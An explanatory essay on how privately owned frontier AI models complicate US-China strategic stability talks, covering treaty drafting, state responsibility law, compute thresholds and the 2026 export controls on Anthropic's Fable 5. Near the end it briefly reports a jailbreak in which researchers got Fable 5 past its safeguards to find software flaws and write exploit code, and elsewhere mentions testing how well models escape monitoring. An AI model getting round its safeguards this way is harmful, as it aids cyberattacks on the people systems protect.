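# Private AI companies in arms control and strategic stability talks between governments

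## Strategic stability talks and the companies that build frontier AI

Arms control is cooperation between rival governments to limit weapons, or to make war by accident or misjudgement less likely. It includes treaties that cap missiles, bans on whole classes of weapon, and small practical arrangements such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Since 2024 the United States and China have held talks on artificial intelligence with some of the same aims. But the most capable AI systems belong to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies are not parties to negotiations between governments, yet they would have to carry out much of what governments might promise about AI. A government that wants to make such a promise, or to judge a rival's,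 has to work out how far a government's promises bind its country's companies.

### What the nuclear agreements protected

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for a decisive military advantage. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear planning, and simple arithmetic explains much of it. Suppose two countries each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. An attacker that fires everything destroys at most 50 of the other side's missiles and has none left to face the remaining 50. Because both sides know this, neither has much incentive to strike first.

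Now put ten warheads on each missile. Twenty missiles carry 200 warheads, enough for all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80 missiles in reserve. The number of missiles is the same and nobody's intentions have changed, but in a crisis each side now has a reason to fire before the other does. (Submarines spoil the sums, because an attacker cannot find them. That is much of their value to nuclear powers.)

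Governments hold strategic stability talks with each other to preserve that stability, whether or not they are seeking a treaty. When nuclear talks produced a treaty, the governments could usually carry it out. New START, the US-Russian agreement that took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The American president needed the Senate's consent to ratify it. After that, the president could comply by giving orders, because the Air Force and the Navy held the weapons. No private owner could sell a missile to a foreign customer, publish its design or refuse to take it out of service. Verification was also easier because the weapons covered by the treaty were on military bases, which each government could open to the other's inspectors.

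### Who decides about a frontier model

Frontier AI is relevant to both halves of the definition of strategic stability. A model that finds weaknesses in an opponent's computer networks could make a first strike more tempting, and both governments already talk about a race. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the September summit that Trump had repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins". But the developer, not the state, owns the model, decides when to train and release it, employs most of the people who understand it, and sells it to the public.

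Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US-China dialogue written before the talks opened, calls AI the first technology of such importance that no government developed or incubated. The claim is roughly true of the models now at issue, but slightly overstated for AI in general, since American defence agencies funded AI research for decades.

The US government relies on AI companies' consent to test their advanced models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most model-testing expertise in the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but it cannot license a model or stop its release. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and encouraged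 developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap" because the officials who can test models have no authority over them, and most agencies that do have authority are not set up for testing.

The same analysis finds a similar gap in Beijing, where many ministries and security bodies have a stake in AI but none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. So the mismatch is not unique to American capitalism, though the Chinese state may well find it easier to pressure a company once it has decided what it wants.

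### Contractors have always built weapons

One objection is that AI companies may be nothing new, since private firms made the nuclear arsenal and arms control worked anyway. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors that produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and Lockheed built the Polaris submarine missile and later Trident.

Contractors employed many of the weapons engineers, and people outside government have helped decide what the United States could sign. In 1978 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories argued in person to President Carter against a complete ban on nuclear tests. The University of California ran both laboratories under contract. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, later took credit for changing Carter's mind. In 2010 the Obama administration won Senate approval for New START partly by pledging about $85 billion over ten years for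 the nuclear weapons complex, which contractors run.

But DuPont built Hanford at the government's request, on government land, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it never owned the plutonium. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made state ownership of such material the law. Lockheed supplies Trident missiles to the US Navy and, through the US government, to the British one, but it cannot build extra missiles on its own account and look for buyers. When a treaty cuts missile numbers, the contractor loses orders and may lobby hard, but it has no missiles to withhold. By contrast, a frontier AI developer already has the model and runs it on servers that it owns or rents. It has paying users, and the state is one customer among many.

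Private manufacture alone would not be much of an obstacle; the difference lies in who owns the finished product and who decides whether to make it. Foreign governments seem to have noticed this difference. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower AI development, continued American chip restrictions and some cooperation with China. ABC News reported that within days China's foreign ministry was warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", a public response that the Soviet foreign ministry would probably not have made to an essay by the president of DuPont.

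The mismatch is best read as a description of present powers and habits. Ownership and control follow from law, which governments can change. The United States showed some of its power over these companies in June 2026, when it used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The chemical industry is probably a closer precedent than DuPont or Lockheed, because its plants served ordinary customers while handling substances that could also become weapons.

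### The company at the second table

In the 1988 article "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics", the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation between governments as a two-level game. Leaders must satisfy both the other government and the legislators, parties, industries and unions at home whose support they need for the deal to hold. Putnam called the range of deals that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Approval at home need not mean a vote. If an agreement cannot work without an industry's cooperation, that industry has a say in ratifying it.

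A company can block a deal that both governments would accept. In a hypothetical example, Washington and Beijing are discussing how long each will test new models for help with biological weapons before release. Beijing suspects that a short test would be for show and will accept nothing under 45 days. The White House would agree to 60. But testing in the United States is voluntary, and the leading American developer will wait no more than 30 days. No deal is possible because the American win-set, the range of terms that could win acceptance at home, stops at 30 days and the Chinese one starts at 45.

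Washington has a few ways out. It can persuade the developer to wait longer, or offer something in return, such as government contracts. It can also pass a law that makes 45 days compulsory, in which case it no longer needs the developer's consent and needs a majority in Congress instead. (The developer will have views on that too.)

Suppose the president signs at 45 days anyway, and the company releases its model on day 31. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, in which a government that meant to keep its word breaks it because it cannot secure compliance at home. To Beijing, this might look exactly like cheating. Involuntary defection matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because a president who wanted to comply with a missile agreement generally could.

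Putnam also noted that a narrow win-set can help a negotiator. An American official who says "our companies will never accept more than 30 days" has a reason to hold firm that the other side cannot easily rebut. But Beijing might not believe the official, particularly after watching Washington cut off foreign users of a leading model by order.

Putnam's theory needs some adjustment to fit AI. His domestic groups mostly approve or reject what negotiators bring home, but frontier developers also hold much of the knowledge about which promises are feasible, such as whether 45 days of testing would reveal anything that 30 would not. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that American technology companies were not united behind the chief executives who asked the UN Security Council for shared rules that September, and pointed to Mark Zuckerberg of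 Meta as a dissenter. An American negotiator may therefore need the consent of several rival firms, and the least willing of them could limit what the negotiator can promise.

### The US-China talks, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security led the American side together with the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

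In Asia Society's judgement, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries in mid-2026. It was also about the easiest kind to reach, because each state commands its own nuclear forces and neither leader needed anything from a company.

The Geneva channel ended after the administration in Washington changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because the officials were generalists from bodies with neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. That may underrate a simpler explanation, that new presidents often drop their predecessors' projects.

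Talks revived at the Beijing summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026. China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the meeting, but the United States at first issued no matching statement.

The dialogue began in New York in September, during trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng just before Xi's state visit, and by 21 September he was calling the meeting a success (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky reported the same day in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

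China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The same round dealt with tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which carries the state broadcaster's account of the ministry's briefing, names He and Bessent as the two sides' leads. The dialogue was the first only under the trade mechanism, since the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva.

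On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, Roytburg reported, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and said that AI should always stay under human control.

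On 26 September, after Xi's visit, the two governments announced what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) listed a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) added that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications. It also reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

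These commitments reach further into companies' business than the Lima statement did. A government can warn another about an incident inside a private laboratory only if it knows about the incident. Bessent went further still in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In the United States, the companies largely decide how to do this testing.

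Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said afterwards that both had agreed guardrails for AI were good, a noticeable shift from September. Bessent gave more detail on American television the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports more than one version of the pledge. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, both sides agree only that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first promise is much broader, and a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would breach it but not the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week later neither side had explained how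 the pledge would work.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue happened. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as due and noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. A week later, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China-U.S. AI Dialogue Discuss Next?", 2026), still described it as "set for November". By 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place.

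Officials may have counted Shenzhen itself. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised his speech as promising "a new Shenzhen dialogue". Equally, officials may have let the date slip. Abiri answers the question in the title by arguing that the two governments should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. That item would depend on companies more than any other under discussion.

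### A trade channel, with nuclear talks elsewhere

Nuclear negotiators do not run this dialogue, and arms controllers did not run the Geneva meeting either. Bessent leads for the United States because the dialogue grew out of trade talks that the president had already assigned to him, and because he has a long-standing interest in AI. The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability explicitly covers strategic stability and emerging technology, and Asia Society calls it the natural home for the arms-control side of an AI dialogue. In the same analysis, however, Asia Society doubts that an arms-control framework would work for talks about testing and releasing commercial models, because so much money is at stake.

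The Treasury route has some merit, since Bessent is close to the president and economic officials are used to dealing with companies. But his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience in AI policy, so it must rely on CAISI and others for expertise.

AI is now also on the same agenda as tariffs and chips. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. A concession on AI safety could be traded for something else. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could easily end too.

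Chinese officials describe the AI dialogue as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". A foreign ministry spokesperson used the phrase in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and Xi repeated it in Shenzhen. They mean steady relations in general, including trade, so their use of a term familiar from nuclear policy is not a sign that warheads are under discussion.

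Governments have made little progress on limiting warheads. New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, but China has few reasons to accept because its arsenal is much smaller. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at just over 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

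Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as the Trump-Xi meeting. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks, but gave no date for it. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they announced no arms control negotiations, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions.

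## Wording a promise that covers private companies

Governments can make some promises about AI without needing anything from companies. When Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions, they were talking about their own armed forces. Private firms may supply the software, but officers under government orders decide how to use it. A promise about how anyone trains, tests or releases a frontier model is harder to give, because the government would mostly be promising how other people will behave.

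Many useful promises depend on both governments and companies. Officials would issue the incident warnings now under discussion, for example, but only after a company alerted them. A drafter therefore has to decide early whose conduct the text covers and what the government will owe if a company doesn't cooperate. International law has default answers to these questions, and they are more lenient toward governments than many people expect.

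### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible for what its ministries, courts, soldiers and police do, but generally not for what its companies do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set this out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts generally treat their main rules as binding custom. The Commission accepted that a state could in theory be held responsible for everything its nationals and companies do, but rejected the idea, partly to recognise that private people act independently of the state.

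Article 5 makes an exception for a company that the law has given some governmental authority, but only while the company is using that authority. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose arrests count as acts of the state but whose ticket sales don't. Like the ticket sales, a frontier developer's subscription sales aren't acts of the state. If Congress let a private laboratory decide which models were safe to release, however, those decisions would probably count as acts of the United States.

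Article 8 covers a company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This test is hard to meet. In the 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for that support, but not for everything the contras did, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations. A war crimes tribunal later applied a looser test, "overall control", to the Yugoslav wars, but the Court declined to follow it in 2007. If arming rebels does not make a state responsible for their acts, a cloud contract with an AI company certainly does not make it responsible for the company's. Article 8 would require something like a defence ministry telling a developer to carry out a specific cyber operation.

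The same rules apply to China, and even to companies that a state owns. The Commission cites a case in which Iran's national oil company seized a foreign firm's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. Where tribunals found that a state had used its control to get a particular result, they attributed the conduct to the state. So a small state shareholding in a Chinese developer, or a Communist Party committee inside it, would not by itself make the training of a model an act of China. American officials who assume that Beijing answers for whatever its companies do are making a political claim, possibly a fair one, rather than a legal one.

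A single episode can involve both a government's act and a company's. The export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was plainly an act of the United States. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Cutting off American users as well was arguably the company's own act.

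The Commission's rule is a default that applies in the absence of a "specific undertaking or guarantee", so a government can promise to take responsibility for what its companies do.

### What a government owes for companies it does not control

Even without such a promise, a government can be at fault for failing to prevent harm by private actors. The Commission's standard example is a crowd seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the crowd's actions, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building or win it back. Lawyers call this a due diligence obligation, a promise to take reasonable steps to prevent something, which a state breaks only if its steps were inadequate. An obligation of result, by contrast, is a promise that something will or will not happen, and a state breaks it whenever the outcome differs.

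The fullest account of due diligence for companies comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it, and the state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. Nauru had sponsored a mining company and wanted to know how far it could be held liable. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, 2011) answered that "ensure" here means due diligence, so the sponsor must make the "best possible efforts" to secure compliance. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) explains that the sponsor does not have to achieve compliance in every case.

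The International Law Observer quotes a clause that frees a sponsoring state from liability if it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance". Nauru had asked whether passing a law would be enough. The chamber wanted more, including enforcement, and expected stricter measures for riskier activities. It also held that a state could not meet its duty merely by signing a contract with the company.

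CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with developers are weaker than the contracts that the chamber found insufficient. If the United States accepted a seabed-style duty for frontier AI now, it would therefore probably be in breach until it passed a law.

More recently, the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change. It advised that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction (quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, 2025). Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the opinion creates no direct international obligations for businesses, but holds that states have binding duties even if they have left the climate treaties.

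No court has held that a similar duty already covers AI, and both opinions were advisory. States have a general duty not to let people use their territory to harm other states, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that it covers a model that damages foreign hospitals or power grids. The argument is much weaker for training a model, which harms nobody by itself, so a government that wants to hear about its rival's training runs will have to negotiate for that information.

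### Answering for companies in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains the best-known promise of the kind the Commission had in mind. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, but the United States, where the telephone company AT&T already owned a satellite, wanted to allow private business there. They compromised on Article VI, which makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state.

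In January 2018, for example, the Californian start-up Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission because it doubted that others could track objects so small. If the satellites had caused the United States to breach the Outer Space Treaty, the US government could not have avoided responsibility by pointing out that it had forbidden the launch. Swarm later paid a $900,000 penalty. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article VI of the treaty makes everything a private operator does in space an act of its state, or only makes the state responsible for keeping the operator within the treaty.

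The phrase about authorization and continuing supervision is well worth borrowing for AI. Anyone training a frontier model would need a licence, and the licensing agency would keep monitoring them after granting it. But governments could accept full responsibility for space companies in 1967 because the private space industry barely existed and no American company could reach orbit without a government rocket. Large AI companies can already train frontier models without any state's help. Other countries can also see a launch and track what it leaves in orbit, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

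Signing such a clause also does not create the supervision it requires. In August 2025, 58 years after the treaty, an executive order directed the US Commerce Department to propose a way to authorize new kinds of activity in orbit that existing licences did not clearly cover.

### Ordering states to legislate

A government can also promise to pass a law without promising that everyone will obey it. The UN Security Council imposed this kind of duty on every member state in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. Khan's suppliers included ordinary businesses, among them a Malaysian manufacturer that said it did not know what its parts were for.

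In Resolution 1540 the Council ordered states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors who make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also required controls over related materials, including accounting, physical protection and export checks. A state without such laws is in breach even if no smuggler ever sets foot there. A state with good laws that it enforces is not in breach when a smuggler gets past them. (The Chemical Weapons Convention also obliges its members to legislate, in more detail and with inspections.)

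The resolution's weakness is in the words "appropriate effective". The Council did not define them, and the committee that collects national reports cannot punish anyone, so after two decades many states still had gaps in their laws.

An AI agreement could copy the duty to legislate, preferably with a deadline and a list of what the law must contain. It could also sensibly adapt the duty to protect materials by requiring developers to guard their model weights (the trained parameters) against theft. The ban itself transfers badly because frontier models, unlike nerve agents, have legitimate private uses. They are commercial products with enormous numbers of users, so governments could at most outlaw particular uses.

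The UN Security Council is also unlikely to order countries to legislate, because the United States and China can each veto the order and Trump has already rejected global control of AI. The two governments could still write a duty to legislate into their own agreement.

### One promise in three drafts

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree in principle to "notify the other side before any training run above 10^26 operations". An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models above it to the US government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence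 Governance*).

Lawyers could turn the promise into at least three different texts:

- **Result.** "No training run above 10^26 operations shall begin in either country unless its government has notified the other 30 days before."
- **Due diligence.** "Each government shall take all reasonable measures to learn of such runs in its country, and to notify the other before they begin."
- **Duty to legislate.** "Within 12 months, each government shall enact and enforce a law requiring anyone who plans such a run to report it 60 days before. It shall pass each report to the other government within 30 days."

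Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without telling anyone, and Beijing learns of it from the launch announcement. The company is not a party to the agreement, so under all three drafts it can break only American law. Whether the United States is in breach depends on which draft was adopted and on what Washington had done beforehand.

| Draft | No US reporting law | Law in force and enforced, but the company hides the run | Law in force, but officials ignore the signs |
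|---|---|---|---|
| Result | United States in breach; company has broken no reporting law | United States in breach; company has broken US law | United States in breach; company has broken US law |
| Due diligence | United States probably in breach | Only the company is at fault, under US law | United States in breach; company has broken US law |
| Duty to legislate | United States in breach once 12 months have passed, even if nobody trains anything | Only the company is at fault, under US law | United States in breach, unless the negotiators left out "and enforce" |

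The strangest outcome, in the top left corner, is that a company acts lawfully and its country still breaks an international agreement. Washington could not reply that a private company's act is not its own, because the government itself failed to give notice. Nor could it blame Congress for failing to pass a law. The International Law Commission is clear that a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse, and that legislatures and even the parts of a federation are organs of the state. Force majeure, the defence for events beyond a state's control, would probably fail too, because the negotiators should have foreseen that a company might keep quiet.

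The main reason to sign the result draft still is that compliance is much easier to judge from outside. To establish a breach, Beijing would need to show only that the run took place and that no notice came. Under due diligence, it would have to argue about what American officials could reasonably have known, using evidence mostly in American hands.

Due diligence also makes it easier for a government to cheat and blame a company. An official can hint to a developer that it need not disclose its next run, and if the run is discovered, the government can claim that the company misled it. If the other side could prove the hint, it could show that the government had not been diligent, and an actual instruction might make the run an act of the state under Article 8. But such proof is rare. Each government therefore has a reason to want the result draft for its rival and due diligence for itself,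 but the same text will bind both, so at least one will have to compromise.

Negotiators shouldn't rely too much on the labels either. The Commission mentions a 1985 Italian case in which the European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair trial as an obligation of result, but then examined what more Italy could have done. A tribunal might do the same with an AI agreement. Specifying the steps a government must take is safer than having it promise only "reasonable measures".

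The best version would probably combine two duties. Each government would have to pass a law by a fixed date requiring companies to report planned runs, and would have a strict duty to notify the other government within, say, 72 hours of learning about one. The strict duty would cover only what officials do themselves. A government would breach it by holding a report past the deadline, whatever the reason, but not if a company had lied to it. Each side would still need a way to verify when the other's officials learned of a run and whether companies were reporting honestly.

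### How a compute threshold can miss the frontier

All three drafts set the same trigger, 10^26 training operations, which may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance records. Kaplan credits better algorithms. If any of the drafts had been in force all year, Anthropic could have trained those models without notifying anyone, and the United States would have complied with the agreement while Beijing learned very little about them.

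The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26, so a threshold might still catch the systems that matter most.

Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods do the same work with a third of the computing. On those figures, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations. Another improvement of the same size would cut that to about 3 × 10^25, well below the threshold. A fixed number in a treaty would then cover less of the frontier every year, even if everyone complied.

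Lowering the compute threshold helps for a while. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day as Kaplan that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company called 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, and that since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10^25 to identify general-purpose models for extra scrutiny. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes the proposal more credible than a company's usual advice about regulation. But 2,500 chips could reach 10^25 in the same four months, so many more firms would have to report, and a training run would be easier to hide.

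Governments could use a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers, can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital cites three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses that scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149.

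Anthropic would combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next generation of models. These tests may well measure danger better than compute does, but they won't work for a promise to notify before training, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Planned compute is one of the few things a developer knows in advance. Capability tests would fit a promise about release.

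A sensible text would require advance notice of training runs above a threshold, starting at about 10^25 operations. It would count all the training that goes into a model, so that a company couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting one run into two, and it would require the parties to review the number every year. It could also require the largest developers to report every major run, even those below the threshold.

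### Whether to promise anything at all

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, would advise against most of this. They want the US-China dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test for and reduce these risks. The two sides would not trade concessions, and neither should aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms".

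Their model is the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that the two governments negotiated when and where to make the statement, but that each would have kept to the policy anyway. They call this "parallel," a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They would keep chip controls, limits on open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models out of the talks.

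The drafting problems above are a good argument for exchanging testing methods instead. Such an exchange has no threshold to go out of date, and a company that stays silent cannot put its government in breach. It also suits a government that, like the present American one, lacks the legal power to keep a stricter promise.

But parallel restraint works best when neither side has to give up much. Neither president wanted to give a computer control of nuclear weapons, so neither needed the other's promise. A developer that holds back a finished model for 45 days loses customers, and an American company will reasonably ask whether its Chinese competitors are waiting too. Exchanging best practices can't give it that assurance, but a promise that each side makes on condition that the other does the same might. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, wants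 agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines, for example around AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft.

MacCarthy and Schonander don't permanently rule out red lines or limits on release, but they want a gradual process to build some trust first. The disagreement is partly about whether trust has to come before commitments, and the Cold War record suggests that it doesn't always. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile. They did not trust each other much, but the duty was narrow, both could see launches for themselves, and their own forces owned all the missiles. A binding duty to give notice of training runs would also be narrow, but governments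 cannot yet see the runs for themselves and do not own all the systems being trained.

For now, MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about testing, because the methods change too quickly for a treaty. Binding terms make more sense for notices and warnings, which place little burden on a company, provided that each government passes its reporting law before the duty takes effect. Washington could sign the result draft now, but it would be risking its reputation on the honesty of companies that it cannot yet compel to report.

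A government that doesn't want to be legally bound has to word its public statements carefully. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because its president and ministers had publicly said it would, even though France had signed nothing and received nothing in return. The Court looked for an intention to be bound, so a president who announces that "no American company will release a dangerous model untested" and wants to avoid a legal commitment should add that this is a statement of policy.

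## Securing the legal power to make companies comply

If Washington offers Beijing a deal in which every new frontier model is tested for 45 days before release, Chinese officials will want to know who in the American government could stop a company from releasing one early. American officials should ask the same about the Chinese government, though many assume they already know the answer.

To make companies comply, a government first needs a statute, since officials who act without one may lose in court. It also needs an agency with enough engineers to notice when a company breaks the rules, and penalties large enough that companies would rather comply. California's AI safety law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a leading developer could treat as part of the cost of launching early. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide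 turnover, which is much harder to ignore.

The arrangement also has to survive a change of government. Biden's rule requiring companies to report AI training runs above 10^26 operations lasted less than fifteen months, because the next president could end it with a signature. A statute is safer, although a president who dislikes it can still enforce it weakly.

The American government tried out several of its powers over frontier developers in 2026. It mostly improvised.

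### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, came with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

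The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The worldwide shutdown was therefore not entirely a free choice.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not cover. The department sent Nvidia one in 2022 to stop sales of its best AI chips to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies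 essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic that they knew of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems had led to the controls.

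Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was trivial. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that every one it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before release and approved it, which, if true, means that approval by one part of the government didn't protect Anthropic from another part.

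Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

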